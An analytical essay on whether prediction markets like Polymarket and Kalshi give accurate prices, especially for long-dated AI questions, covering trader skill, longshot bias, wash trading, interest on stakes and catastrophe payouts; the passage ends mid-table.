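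Savers want their money to grow. Shares in companies can pay all their holders over time, but prediction markets only move money between users and take fees. An exchange could pay interest on the money at stake, but ordinary investments would still be better for savers.

Gamblers will accept losses for excitement, but they want quick results and events they already follow. In late March 2024, bettors had staked £5,190 on who would win that summer's Wimbledon, the biggest event in tennis, but £227,421 on a match in progress at a minor tournament in Naples. Few questions about policy or technology are as exciting to bet on as a live match.

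Informed traders, whom the essay calls "sharps", would join the market if the other two groups did. Without those groups, each informed trader is like a poker player whose opponents are all champions. Whitaker and Mazlish also considered hedgers, but thought people mostly want protection against changes in market prices, such as the level of the S&P 500 share index, and that ordinary financial products already provide it.

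They concluded that lifting legal restrictions wouldn't make prediction markets dramatically larger. They noted that in Britain, where such betting is legal, people had staked only about as much on the US presidential election as on a single cricket match. They acknowledged that they might be wrong.

### What happened next

They were wrong about the size of the market. The combined monthly volume of Polymarket and Kalshi, an exchange regulated by the US government, was $0.8 billion in July 2024. It reached $26 billion in May 2026 and $53 billion in July 2026, largely because of sports, according to *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026). July 2026 may have been unusually busy because it included the last rounds of the football World Cup, but even the May figure is more than thirty times the July 2024 volume.

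Regulation also seems to have mattered more than Whitaker and Mazlish thought. Kalshi could first list election contracts in October 2024, when combined volume rose to $4.5 billion from $0.9 billion in September. The approaching election must explain some of that increase.

Their account of who would trade, and on what, was much more accurate. Sports make up about 90% of Kalshi's volume, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026). Its writer, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, judged 6,797 of about 194,000 markets potentially useful to someone other than the bettors. Trading in these markets peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and was about $466 million a month in early 2026. The median useful market had $81,000 of trading at the peak and $42,000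 later. The writer relied on personal judgement to decide which markets were useful, and now runs a company that provides AI forecasters, but the gap between trading in useful markets and total trading is too large for either fact to explain.

Whitaker and Mazlish correctly said that gamblers want quick, exciting events, but they misjudged how many gamblers an exchange could attract by offering them. Their claim that there would be no liquid "markets on everything" without subsidies has held up so far. Gamblers who came for sports might still move on to other questions. The Asterisk writer included entertaining questions in Google's internal prediction market to get people to use it, but has found no consistent spillover from sports to other questions on the public exchanges.

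### Separating skill from luck

The exchanges' growth has produced records of real-money trades that show who pays whom. Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain. Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung used them in *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026) to ask whether the crowd or a minority of traders makes prices accurate. Their data cover 1.72 million accounts, 98,906 events and about $13.8 billion of volume from 2023 to 2025.

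Total profit is a poor measure of skill, because someone can get rich on one lucky bet. LeCompte explains in *Wisdom of a Few?* that the researchers instead compared the direction of each account's trades with what random choices would have produced. A simple version of such a test keeps the sizes and prices of an account's real trades but tosses a coin to decide whether each was a purchase or a sale. Reversing a trade at the same price turns a profit into an equal loss. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the account would have made by guessing.

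Suppose an account made 20 equal bets at even odds and won 15. Random guessing would do at least that well about 2% of the time, so the record looks like skill. Another account made $1 million on one bet and a few dollars on nine others. Random guessing would also win the $1 million bet half the time, so this account doesn't pass the test for skill, although it made far more money.

The test gave roughly these groups:

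| Group | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Market makers | 0.1% |
| Skilled winners | 3.1% |
| Other winners, whose gains could be luck | about 30% |
| Losers | 67% |

About 54,000 accounts, or 3.14%, were classed as skilled. According to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the ‘Wisdom of Crowds’ on Polymarket*, only 12% of the top earners counted as skilled, and about 60% of the lucky winners later lost money.

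When a test covers so many accounts, some will pass by luck, so their later results are the important evidence. LeCompte reports that 44% of the traders classed as skilled were classed as skilled again in later data. Luck alone should have produced a figure closer to 3%. It is easier for active accounts to pass both times, which might explain some of the difference but surely not most of it.

The skilled traders also seem to be informed. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gómez-Cram reports that their trades predict both later prices and final outcomes, and that they react as soon as news arrives. The majority of traders generate most of the volume without improving accuracy, and Gómez-Cram concludes that their losses fund the informed minority.

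### Does the majority fund accuracy?

The word "fund" is accurate in the sense that the winners' money came from the losers, but on an exchange without subsidies that would be true even if everyone had guessed. The skilled traders and market makers collect only a little over 30% of the profits. The rest goes to winners whom the test couldn't distinguish from lucky ones. Some of them may be skilled people with too few trades to prove it, but on these figures most of what gamblers lose goes to other gamblers.

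Gómez-Cram and colleagues observed only a market in which the majority stayed, so they can't show what prices would be without it, or whether accuracy depends on it. A trader who cares only about money would leave a market with no losers, since skilled traders as a group can't profit from one another. But that doesn't show how many losers are needed to keep skilled traders. Perhaps half the present losses would keep nearly all of them, or perhaps the best would leave for the stock market. MEXC's *Polymarket Accuracy Driven by 3.14% of Traders, Study Finds* calls it an open question whether the skilled traders will stay.

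The Good Judgment Project's elite market was accurate after the organisers removed most of the traders, but it used play money and a program that always offered to trade. The ideal test would be a change that drove casual bettors away from some questions but not from similar ones, such as a rule that only some places adopted. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

A second problem is that traders can profit without being better at predicting outcomes. Joshua Della Vedova analysed 222 million trades (abstract reproduced in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*) and found that ordinary users picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it about half the time and made $133 million. This can happen because profit also depends on the price. Someone who pays 62 cents for a share worth 60 loses 2 cents on average, even though the share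 usually wins, and the seller gains 2 cents on average without having to know more about the event.

Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, found a similar pattern in 588 million Polymarket trades. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders tended to post offers and wait for others to accept them, while unsuccessful traders tended to accept existing offers. Performance persisted modestly from month to month, though Akey and colleagues warn that this may be an effect of which accounts remain in the sample.

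Gómez-Cram and colleagues put market makers in a separate group, and a trader who merely waits for good prices wouldn't be the first to react to news. So the skilled minority probably includes many informed traders and some who are only patient. The majority's losses therefore pay for both information and the willingness to post offers, and we can't tell from profits alone how much goes to each.

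These studies also don't separate knowing whether an event will happen from knowing when (*Whether Is Not When*, 2026). A trader may be good at predicting whether something will happen but poor at predicting its date, and a question about when AI will reach some milestone is mostly about the date.

### Bettors who pay too much for Yes

The clearest evidence that uninformed traders support liquidity comes from Kalshi, which records whether the person who accepted each offer was buying Yes or No. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) uses 41.6 million trades across 478,167 markets to compare "single-name" markets, about a particular person or company, with "broad-based" ones, about things like inflation or a share index. Someone can easily have private information about a single-name market, but hardly anyone can about a broad-based one.

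One of their single-name examples was a market on whether Amazon founder Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. Bezos's stepson mentioned the family's plans at a university fraternity event, and fraternity members bought No. The price of Yes fell from about 70 cents to 30 cents, and Bezos didn't attend.

Trades moved prices more in single-name markets, and almost all of the movement was permanent, which suggests that the traders were informed. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, market makers would respond by charging a much wider spread, but the actual spread was only modestly wider. Market makers also earned more per contract in single-name markets, 1.91 cents compared with 0.82 cents.

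They make this money by holding their positions until the market settles. In single-name markets they won on 63.4% of contracts and gained 16.34 cents on average when they won. They lost 23.13 cents when they lost, but they lost less often:

0.634 × 16.34 − 0.366 × 23.13 ≈ 1.9 cents.

They won so often because other people overpaid for Yes. At every price level in these markets, Yes won less often than the price implied. Most of the questions resolved No, and optimists' losses on them more than covered what market makers lost to people such as the fraternity members.

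This supports the claim that uninformed traders make markets liquid. The drawback is that the prices are wrong in a predictable direction, as they must be for the market makers to profit. A market on what a particular AI company will do would belong in the single-name group. Because the company's employees know more than everyone else, the market may attract liquidity only if many people overpay for Yes. The true probability would then probably be somewhat below the price.

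Bartlett and O'Hara's study can't show what would happen if the optimists left. Market makers might withdraw, as theory predicts, or they might stay and charge a wider spread. It also can't show how far a subsidy could replace the optimists, since Kalshi's payments for posting offers were tiny by comparison.

### Unrepresentative traders and a limit on bets

During the 2024 presidential election, critics complained that prediction market prices must be biased because the traders were mostly young men. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, tested this with trade-level data supplied by Kalshi. Kalshi's election traders were very unlike the electorate: 86% were male and half were under 30.

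In their model, the error in a price equals the difference in partisanship between traders' money and the electorate, multiplied by the effect of partisanship on people's beliefs about who will win. There is no error if either is zero. If traders' money is 10 percentage points more Republican than the electorate, and Republicans rate their candidate's chances 20 points higher than Democrats do, the price for the Republican candidate is 2 points too high.

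On Kalshi, people who traded once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the worst returns, while those with more than 5,000 trades put 64% on Donald Trump and had the best. Among traders with over 100 trades, the politics of their home area had almost no relation to which candidate they backed.

Traders who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume. If casual traders' share of selling was about as small as their share of buying, then at least 86% of the volume was between two heavy traders. This is evidence against the idea that serious traders won't trade with one another. Some heavy traders are probably heavy gamblers, and others are market makers passing positions along, but not every trade needs a casual bettor on one side.

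On the national race, the four exchanges and bookmakers without a tight limit on bets had Brier scores of 0.166–0.185, and the three poll-based models had scores of 0.241–0.252 (0 is perfect and 1 is worst). This is limited evidence that the markets were better, because there was only one national race and Trump won it. Someone who gave Trump a 58% chance every day would have scored 0.176, and someone who gave him 50% would have scored 0.25. Crane and Strumpf also found that Kalshi beat the models in the seven battleground states and in 19 Senate races, but the outcomes of those races were related to each other.

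PredictIt, an exchange that limits each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219. Its traders had also been more partisan. In 2016, registered Republicans there put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats 36%. Crane and Strumpf think the limit keeps profit-seeking traders from betting enough to outweigh those who bet on their own side. This is plausible and suggests that markets are less accurate when informed people can't bet much, but the comparison rests on one small exchange that differs from the others in many ways.

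DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* describes a less favorable study of the 2024 election. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University examined about 2,500 markets and ranked Polymarket as the least accurate platform, followed by Kalshi. Crane and Strumpf scored the platforms on the same contests, but Clinton and Huang included many smaller questions that the platforms didn't all share. Their ranking may therefore partly reflect which platform listed harder questions. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the platform with the most money has the most accurate prices.

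For AI questions, both numbers in Crane and Strumpf's model could be large. People who bet on AI milestones may differ from others in expecting AI to advance quickly. A few traders with no stake in the matter could correct the effect on prices, but only if they were confident enough to bet a lot.

### Does more trading mean more accuracy?

In theory, noise trading can either improve or reduce a market's accuracy. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* adds that information may be spread thinly across many people, in which case a market needs a big crowd to collect it.

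Trading volume is also an unreliable measure of how much information a market has incorporated, because prices can adjust without any trade. This happens in Milgrom and Stokey's model, and it can happen in these markets when people who post offers change their offers in response to news.

In *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2008), the economist Paul Tetlock (not Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project) studied short-term sports and financial contracts on the exchange TradeSports. Prices in more liquid markets were no closer to the outcomes, and were sometimes further away. Tetlock attributed this to people who post offers and are too slow to withdraw them when news arrives. The more of these offers there are, the longer informed traders take to work through them, and the slower the price moves. Deep markets therefore respond less to real information as it arrives, even though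 a random $42 purchase disturbs them less.

An analysis in Asterisk compared trading volume with accuracy on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to March 2026, scoring prices 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more volume were more accurate. Shorter markets showed no statistically significant relationship. Useful markets became more accurate until early 2025 and haven't improved since.

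The difference between long and short markets is relevant to AI questions, most of which run for a long time. One possible reason is that experts take time to arrive. But trading volume was not assigned at random, and popular questions may be easier to forecast. Many also have a long public record of news and commentary that would have improved any forecast.

The evidence is better that markets with very little trading are inaccurate. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House of Representatives races six days before the 2024 election, and they drew less than $250,000 in total, or about $10,000 each. Their Brier score was 0.241, hardly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The polling site FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192, and someone trading on its forecasts could have made money.

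Kalshi had a similar experience with weekly COVID-19 questions, which averaged $8,000 of trading each. Shortly before the Omicron variant spread, the market put the chance that German case numbers would exceed a threshold at 3%, and they exceeded it. One such miss proves little, since 3% events should happen sometimes, but the Asterisk writer counts several large misses.

The largest accuracy study so far covers about a million resolved questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes its finding that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. The pattern held across platforms, including Manifold, where people trade play money, and Metaculus, where they don't trade at all. This counts against the claim that accurate probabilities require people who lose real money, though forecasters on those two sites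 can look up Polymarket's price before forecasting. The study also found systematic over- and underestimation in some highly consequential areas.

Decker (2026) objects in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that this kind of accuracy, called *calibration*, is a low bar. A market that gave every team in every match a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but useless. The Brier score is better because it also rewards forecasts that are correctly close to 0% or 100%. Similarly, a set of AI incident questions that all stood at 2% could be well calibrated without helping anyone decide which incident to prepare for.

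### Long shots

Most AI incident questions have low prices, which are prone to the *favourite–longshot bias*. People pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones, so bets on unlikely outcomes lose more on average. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) found a clear bias of this kind in more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts, although prices were informative overall and became more accurate as markets approached their close.

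Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found that on Polymarket the size of the bias depends on how one counts. They looked at purchases below 10 cents:

| How purchases count | Average return |
|---|---|
| Each dollar counts equally | −19.3% |
| Each contract counts equally | −6.3% |
| Each event counts equally, with its related contracts pooled | +4.1% |

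An event such as an election can have dozens of contracts, one for each candidate, and most are long shots that lose. Counting each contract separately gives these events a lot of weight, while counting dollars gives more weight to the events that attracted the most money. The first figure is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

At a price of 5 cents, these three returns imply true chances of about 4.0%, 4.7% and 5.2%. The bias is therefore small compared with the other errors an AI incident price could contain. The results for technology markets in particular changed with the counting method.

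Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found no fixed group of gamblers behind the bias, although it looks like a payment from people who like long shots. The tenth of accounts most in the habit of buying long shots made 26.6% of the next month's purchases, and they did about as badly per dollar as everyone else who bought them. Bartlett and O'Hara mention an older theory by the economist Hyun Song Shin, in which bettors have no bias. Instead, a bookmaker who fears insiders charges extra for long shots, because an insider who buys one costs the bookmaker the most. If something similar happens in AI incident markets, their prices would be too high because of informed traders, not uninformed ones.

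### Volume that isn't really trading

Some volume comes from *wash trading*, in which people trade with themselves or with accomplices to make a market look busy. These trades transfer no risk, and nobody earns money for information through them, so they make volume a worse guide to a price's reliability.

One sign of it is an account that trades with very few others. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe measured this by squaring the share of an account's trading done with each counterparty and adding up the squares. An account that traded with only one other account scores 1, and one that split its trading evenly between two scores 0.5. They excluded buyers scoring 0.5 or more, who were 17.7% of accounts but made 3.9% of purchases by value.

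The first number probably overstates the problem, since someone who placed one small bet and never came back also scores 1. Akey and colleagues applied the same threshold only to accounts with at least 100 trades. But a careful wash trader could escape notice by spreading trades across many accounts. If the 3.9% is roughly right, wash trading doesn't change the conclusions about Polymarket as a whole. It could still make up most of the volume in a small market, where a few thousand dollars traded back and forth would be enough.

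Even accurate volume figures are hard to compare. Akey and colleagues valued the 588 million trades in their data at $67 billion, while Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, who used the same data, found that buyers paid $24.6 billion. The larger figure probably counts each share at its full $1 payout. If so, a million shares bought at 3 cents each in a market on an AI disaster would count as $1 million of volume, although the buyers spent $30,000.

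### What professional market makers change

In April 2024 the trading firm Susquehanna became Kalshi's first institutional market maker. Many advocates thought prediction markets lacked sophisticated traders of this kind. Whitaker and Mazlish predicted that its arrival wouldn't make much difference, because the markets were short of savers and gamblers, not firms like Susquehanna.

They seem to have been right about that. Kalshi gives such firms lower fees and different position limits if they agree to keep offering both to buy and to sell. Yet Bartlett and O'Hara cite the exchange's estimate that big institutions account for only about 5% of matched bids and that over 2,000 smaller market makers, some of them individuals, supply the rest. Several of the largest stock-trading firms, including Citadel Securities, stayed away during the period the study covered, partly because they like to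 offset the risk of whatever they hold and usually can't do that with a bet on a single event. Most of the institutions that did come had learned the business in sports betting.

Professionals may also treat casual bettors as their main source of income. Sportsbooks often limit or ban customers who keep winning. Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* notes that Polymarket doesn't, which makes it attractive to quantitative traders, especially as more casual users arrive. Letting winners keep trading helps accuracy to the extent that they are informed, because their bets add information that a sportsbook loses by banning them.

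It is less clear that casual bettors gain much from the narrower spreads. In Dalen's example of a market on the next inflation figure, market makers might offer excellent prices all month and then, in the seconds after the announcement, trade against people who haven't yet seen the news. The average spread would look better even though slower traders did worse when it mattered most. Dalen presents this as a hypothesis for others to test on real data.

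Questions about AI rarely have scheduled announcements, so this problem may be smaller for them, but hedging bets on them is probably no easier. A firm that sells Yes shares on an AI accident could partly protect itself by betting against the stocks of AI companies, which would probably fall if the accident happened. The hedge would be poor, though, and a firm would bother only if it thought the market was large enough.

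## Questions that resolve years from now

Firms that post offers on AI questions also have reason to hesitate because their money could be stuck for years. Anyone who buys the contract on OpenAI announcing AGI may have to hold it until the end of 2029 unless they can sell it sooner.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose a Yes share costs 50 cents and a trader thinks it is worth 60. The expected profit is 10 cents, or 20%, whether the question settles tomorrow or in ten years. A bond that pays 4% a year returns 12.5% over three years and 21.7% over five, so the trade beats the bond only if the question settles within about four years and eight months. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, uses the same two prices and notes that a diversified portfolio might earn 50% or more in five years. A trader who knows that a price is wrong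 may therefore have no financial reason to correct it.

Informed traders who keep $500,000 in a market for five years give up about $108,000 in interest, and they have to win that much from other people just to match the bond. Without a subsidy, uninformed traders therefore have to lose more on a distant question than on a near one that takes the same amount of research.

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) proposes measuring the return that traders demand by using contracts whose outcome is almost certain but which haven't paid out yet. If such a contract trades at 96 cents a year before it pays $1, its buyers want a return of about 4.2%. Part of that return compensates them for locking up their money, and part is for other things, such as the risk that the platform fails to pay.

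### Why prices drift towards 50%

Antweiler (2012) showed in *Long-Term Prediction Markets* that waiting costs the two sides of a market different amounts because they put up different amounts of money. On a question priced at 5 cents, a Yes buyer stakes 5 cents a share and a No buyer stakes 95 cents.

Suppose an AI incident has a 5% chance of happening within two years. If the price falls to 3 cents, a Yes buyer gets a share worth 5 cents on average, an expected return of 67%. If the price rises to 7 cents, a No buyer pays 93 cents for a share worth 95 on average, an expected return of 2.2%, while a two-year bond returns 8.2%. Traders will therefore correct the price that is too low but not the one that is too high. The reverse is true for likely events, so errors toward 50% last longer.

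The range of prices that nobody will correct widens quickly with time. These figures assume that traders agree on the true chance, hold their shares to the end, care only about average returns and could buy the 4% bond instead:

| Years until the question settles | True chance 5% | True chance 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8–8.7% | 48–52% |
| 2 | 4.6–12.2% | 46–54% |
| 5 | 4.1–21.9% | 41–59% |
| 10 | 3.4–35.8% | 34–66% |

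Traders can often sell before a question settles, so if they expect others to correct an error soon, they will bet against smaller errors than they would if they had to wait for the outcome. But when a rare event is ten years away, even a price of 30% might not lead traders who know it is too high to bet against it.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, modeled a market whose traders disagree and value a future dollar less than a present one, so those whose beliefs are close to the price stay out. If traders value a dollar now as much as $1.10 at settlement and the price is 20 cents, everyone who puts the chance between 12% and 22% stays out. Most of that range is below the price, so the market loses more people who would bet on No than on Yes, and the price rises. At 80 cents, the price falls for the same reason. The result depends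 on beliefs being distributed in a reasonably ordinary way, for instance around a single peak.

They then checked prices against outcomes in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a now-closed exchange. Each market lasted about a month or longer, and together they had more than 500,000 trades.

| Price | How often the event happened, all markets | Political markets only |
|---|---|---|
| 20¢ | 15.3% | 10.9% |
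| 80¢ | 87.4% | 92.8% |

The bias was stronger more than 100 days before a market closed, as the theory predicts. But time to closing can't be the whole explanation, because sports markets lasted nearly as long as political ones on average (236 days against 257) and had a much weaker bias. Page and Clemen don't know why politics was different, though they suggest more people may have been trying to manipulate those markets. They also accept that prices might improve over time partly because more information arrives.

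Markets with more trading were not significantly better calibrated, so on this evidence more activity wouldn't have fixed the problem. In theory, with interest rates at 5%, no trader who only wants profit should sell Yes below 5 cents or buy it above 95 cents a year or more before the market resolves, but people did. Page and Clemen suspect that these traders were gambling or wanted to influence the price. A market on a rare and distant AI incident might therefore have trades and a plausible price but hardly anyone trading on information.

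### Paying interest

The obvious solution is to pay traders interest while they wait. This helps the traders most deterred by a long wait, because a No buyer at 93 cents earns interest on 93 cents, while a Yes buyer at 7 cents earns it on 7. If the exchange pays the same rate as the bond on the price each trader paid, traders lose no interest by choosing the market over the bond, and only the expected profit matters.

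Maresca tested this with a simulation, because no market lasting more than a year and a half had opened and settled since the exchanges began paying interest. In each session, ten copies of the language model GPT-5.2 traded in an order book for ten rounds. Each copy had $10,000 and was told to be either moderately or highly tolerant of risk. The event had a true chance of 5% or 95%, and each trader privately saw 200 random draws with that chance. Traders could put money left over at the end into a safe asset or a riskier one resembling the stock market.

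Maresca ran 100 sessions for each combination of wait (four days or two years) and interest (with or without). Over two years, the safe asset paid 8% and the risky one paid 20% on average.

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in the market | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
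| Final bid–ask spread | 1.3¢ | 2.7¢ | 2.3¢ |
| Trading per session | $135,000 | $120,000 | $157,000 |

Making traders wait two years instead of four days added 0.72 percentage points of error to the price, though their average belief stayed close to the true chance. Interest removed about 83% of the added error. It had a much bigger effect on participation than on accuracy, and spreads stayed wider than in the four-day markets.

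The 0.72 points is far less than the 6 points Maresca calculated from an extended version of Antweiler's model. Even with only a sixth of their wealth in the market, the traders kept the price nearly right. But the effect on accuracy also depends on how one measures the price. With the bid–ask midpoint, which Polymarket uses, the effect on final prices was 0.40 points and not statistically significant.

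Maresca also compares the result with biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points and attributes them to Page and Clemen's markets with more than 100 days left. This comparison looks unreliable because, in Page and Clemen's paper, 4.7 points is the error at 20 cents over all time periods, and 10.9% is how often political events priced at 20 cents happened. Maresca's design also isolates the effect of waiting, while their data mix it with other differences between markets.

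The simulation can't show whether people would join such a market, because Maresca put ten traders in each one. Cautious traders rarely took part in the pilot runs, so Maresca left them out. The traders read that the event was two years away, but they didn't experience two years of news, price swings and bills. They all had equally good information for free, so the results don't show who would pay for research. The results do show that a market can have plenty of trading without uninformed traders, at least among language models that disagree slightly.

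Page and Clemen found the bias on Intrade even though it paid interest on balances above $20,000. They suggest that skilled traders have better uses for their money than a savings account. Someone who expects to make 2% on each trade can make more than 10% from five trades in a row, but has to give up all five if the money is locked up. Antweiler's proposal would go further than ordinary interest by having the exchange invest traders' cash in a mix of assets that suits each person's attitude to risk.

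Kalshi began paying 4.05% interest on cash and open positions in October 2024. It now pays 3.50%, to US users who keep an average of at least $250 in their accounts. If positions on the five-year question in the earlier table had earned 3.50%, the price of a 5% event could have risen only to about 8%, instead of 22%, before anyone would correct it.

Polymarket pays 4%, but only in markets that it chooses. In March 2026 the 13 eligible events were about elections, political leaders and a ceasefire, and none were about AI. Polymarket's stated aim was to "keep long-term pricing accurate", and it paid the money from its own treasury, so this is a subsidy in the ordinary sense. Unless it has since added AI questions, the traders who wait longest earn nothing for waiting.

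### Gamblers and subsidies don't shorten the wait

Uninformed traders can push a price far enough from the true chance that informed traders profit by correcting it, but only part of the way. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening within two years, and gamblers push its price up to 20%. Informed traders can profitably buy No until the price falls to about 12%. Below that, they would earn more from a bond, so the price stays at more than twice the true chance despite the extra trading.

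A subsidy through an LMSR does surprisingly little for these questions. Suppose the market shows 10% for an event five years away and a trader knows the right figure is 5%. Moving the price to 5% means staking 0.69b for an average gain of 0.017b, a return of 2.4%, when the bond would return 21.7%. A larger b increases the stake and the gain by the same proportion, so no subsidy is big enough to make the trade worthwhile. A trader who knows that a 1% estimate should be 2% has more reason to trade, because Yes shares are cheap, but would still stop at about 1.6%. A sponsor of a long question should probably pay interest on traders' stakes before increasing b.

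### Contracts that pay after a catastrophe

Interest doesn't help if the contract pays when money has lost its value. Someone who buys a Yes share on whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity collects the dollar only if that happens. By then there may be little to buy, and the exchange may no longer exist.

Let w be the value of a dollar after the event, compared with a dollar if the event doesn't happen. A trader who believes the probability is p and pays a price π gives up π dollars in both cases. The average value of those dollars is π(pw + 1 − p). In return they get one dollar worth w, with probability p. The two are equal when

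π = pw / (pw + 1 − p).

If p is 10% and w is 0.2, the price is 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. Every trader could believe that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and none of them would pay more than 2.2 cents. The same formula shows how little a low price reveals when w is unknown:

| Value of a dollar after the event (w) | Price if the true chance is 10% | True chance if the price is 2% |
|---|---|---|
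| 3 | 25% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 29% |

For an accident that does $1 billion of damage, w is close to 1 for nearly everyone, and the price needs no correction. It may be above 1 for hedgers, such as an insurer or an investor in AI companies. For human extinction, w is zero. A bet on No wins in every world where anyone is left to collect, so the price of Yes should be close to zero whatever people believe. Prices are therefore least informative about the worst AI risks. For AGI, w is harder to estimate, because AGI might make everyone rich or put the trader out of work.

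Extra uninformed traders wouldn't fix this. If they pushed the price from 2.2% to 10%, informed traders who believed the chance was 10% would still sell until the price returned to 2.2%. The LMSR has the same fault because it also pays in dollars. A trader who expects a 10% chance and has a w of 0.2 does best by moving the price to 2.2%, for any b. A forecaster with the same belief and the same w does best by reporting 2.2% in a tournament that pays by Brier score after the event. Interest arrives while money still has its value, but it doesn't change the balance between the two sides because both receive it in proportion to what they hold.

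A long wait for resolution tends to hold a low price up, while a payout that would be worthless after a catastrophe pulls it down. These effects could offset each other and give a long-dated question on an AI catastrophe a plausible price by accident.

Two people who trust each other can avoid the payout problem by paying the pessimist first. The optimist pays $100 today, and the pessimist pays back $200 in 2030 if no catastrophe has happened. An exchange can't easily copy this because it would want the pessimist to deposit the $200 in advance, leaving the pessimist no money from the bet to spend before a catastrophe.

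### Shorter questions

One way around both problems is to ask an *indicator question*, a question that settles soon and whose answer would change the estimate for the distant one. Suppose people put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. The indicator question is whether an AI system will cause a smaller accident of a specified kind next year, which has a 20% chance. If the accident happens, the estimate for 2050 rises to 15%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 2.5%. These estimates are consistent, because 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%.

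A market can price the 20% without much waiting and pay out in ordinary dollars. The 15% and 2.5% are still about 2050, so the market can't supply them and someone has to judge them separately. People may disagree most about these judgments, like the two traders who drew different conclusions from the same exam result. Indicators are more useful for showing which of several stories about the future is coming true than for estimating the distant probability.

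A simpler version asks the distant question with several deadlines. *Whether Is Not When* groups 1,551 Polymarket contracts on geopolitical conflicts into 338 such sets. One week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, traders priced a strike by that date at 20%, by the end of March at 63%, and by the end of the year at 75%. Dividing 20 by 75 implies that traders saw about a 27% chance of a strike by 28 February if one came that year. A reader who saw only the 20% would have thought a strike unlikely.

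Read in this way, the prices mostly held information about whether an event would happen, with only about an eighth of it about when. On the day before the first news report, prices correctly predicted 56% of 208 unscheduled events, compared with all 51 central bank decisions that the study used for comparison. Warnings that an event would happen within a week were more often right when based on the whole set of deadlines.

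This is a fairly discouraging test for AI timeline questions, where the date is most of what people want to know. AI accidents are also unscheduled. But the short deadlines settle quickly, which gives forecasters a record. A set of AI deadlines spread over ten years would have another problem that the Iran contracts mostly avoided. Prices for later deadlines would include more of the bias from waiting, so a reader who subtracted one price from another to get the probability for the period between them would mistake some of that bias for a forecast.

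### Markets that settle on other forecasts

A market can also avoid the long wait by settling on a later forecast instead of the event. For example, a contract on an AI catastrophe by 2050 could pay out in December 2027 at the price, at that time, of a second contract on the same question. A trader who buys at 5 cents gets 8 cents if the second contract is then trading at 8. The trader's money is locked up for about a year, and the payout comes while it is still useful.

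Traders in such a market are predicting what other traders will think. That works if the later traders will know more and act on it. But if everyone expects the price to stay at 5%, then 5% is the most profitable forecast, and someone with good evidence for 10% gains nothing unless others come to accept it within the year. The payout problem also remains. If traders will pay only 2.2 cents for the second contract because of what happens to money in a catastrophe, the first contract settles at 2.2 cents too.

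Traders would also have a reason to manipulate the later price. Even small random trades moved Manifold's prices for weeks, so a trader with a large position could move the price shortly before settlement and be fairly confident that others wouldn't fully reverse it. Polymarket largely fixed this problem in its Bitcoin contracts by averaging the price over 60 seconds, but a thinly traded AI market would need an average over months, and even that would only make manipulation more expensive.

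Settling a contract on a panel's forecast solves more of these problems. The contract might pay according to the median probability that LEAP's experts give in December 2027. The experts have no money at stake in the catastrophe, so their answers don't depend on what a dollar would be worth afterwards. A related method, *reciprocal scoring*, uses no market and rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another group working on the same question.

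In both cases, people are paid for predicting what a group of respected forecasters will think. If the whole group shares a mistake, the best-paid trader will share it too, and a trader with correct information that the panel lacks earns nothing from it until the panel learns it. Panel members would also have to stay out of the market, since they could bet on their own answers. And if a sponsor already trusts the panel enough to settle contracts on it, the market adds only an early guess at the panel's next monthly survey.

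## How much trading real AI questions attract

Traders have mostly avoided long waits by betting on AI questions that settle within weeks. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million the week before. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026 at 11–15%. Traders on Manifold thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036.

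### Five kinds of AI question

Most AI contracts on these sites are about products and leaderboards, companies' finances, timelines, policy or incidents. The table gives examples of the first four from Polymarket. Most of the figures come from Struct, a data service that tracks the exchange's trades. Its "liquidity" figure is roughly the value of the offers waiting in the order book.

| Kind of question | Contract | Date of figures | Trading |
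|---|---|---|---|
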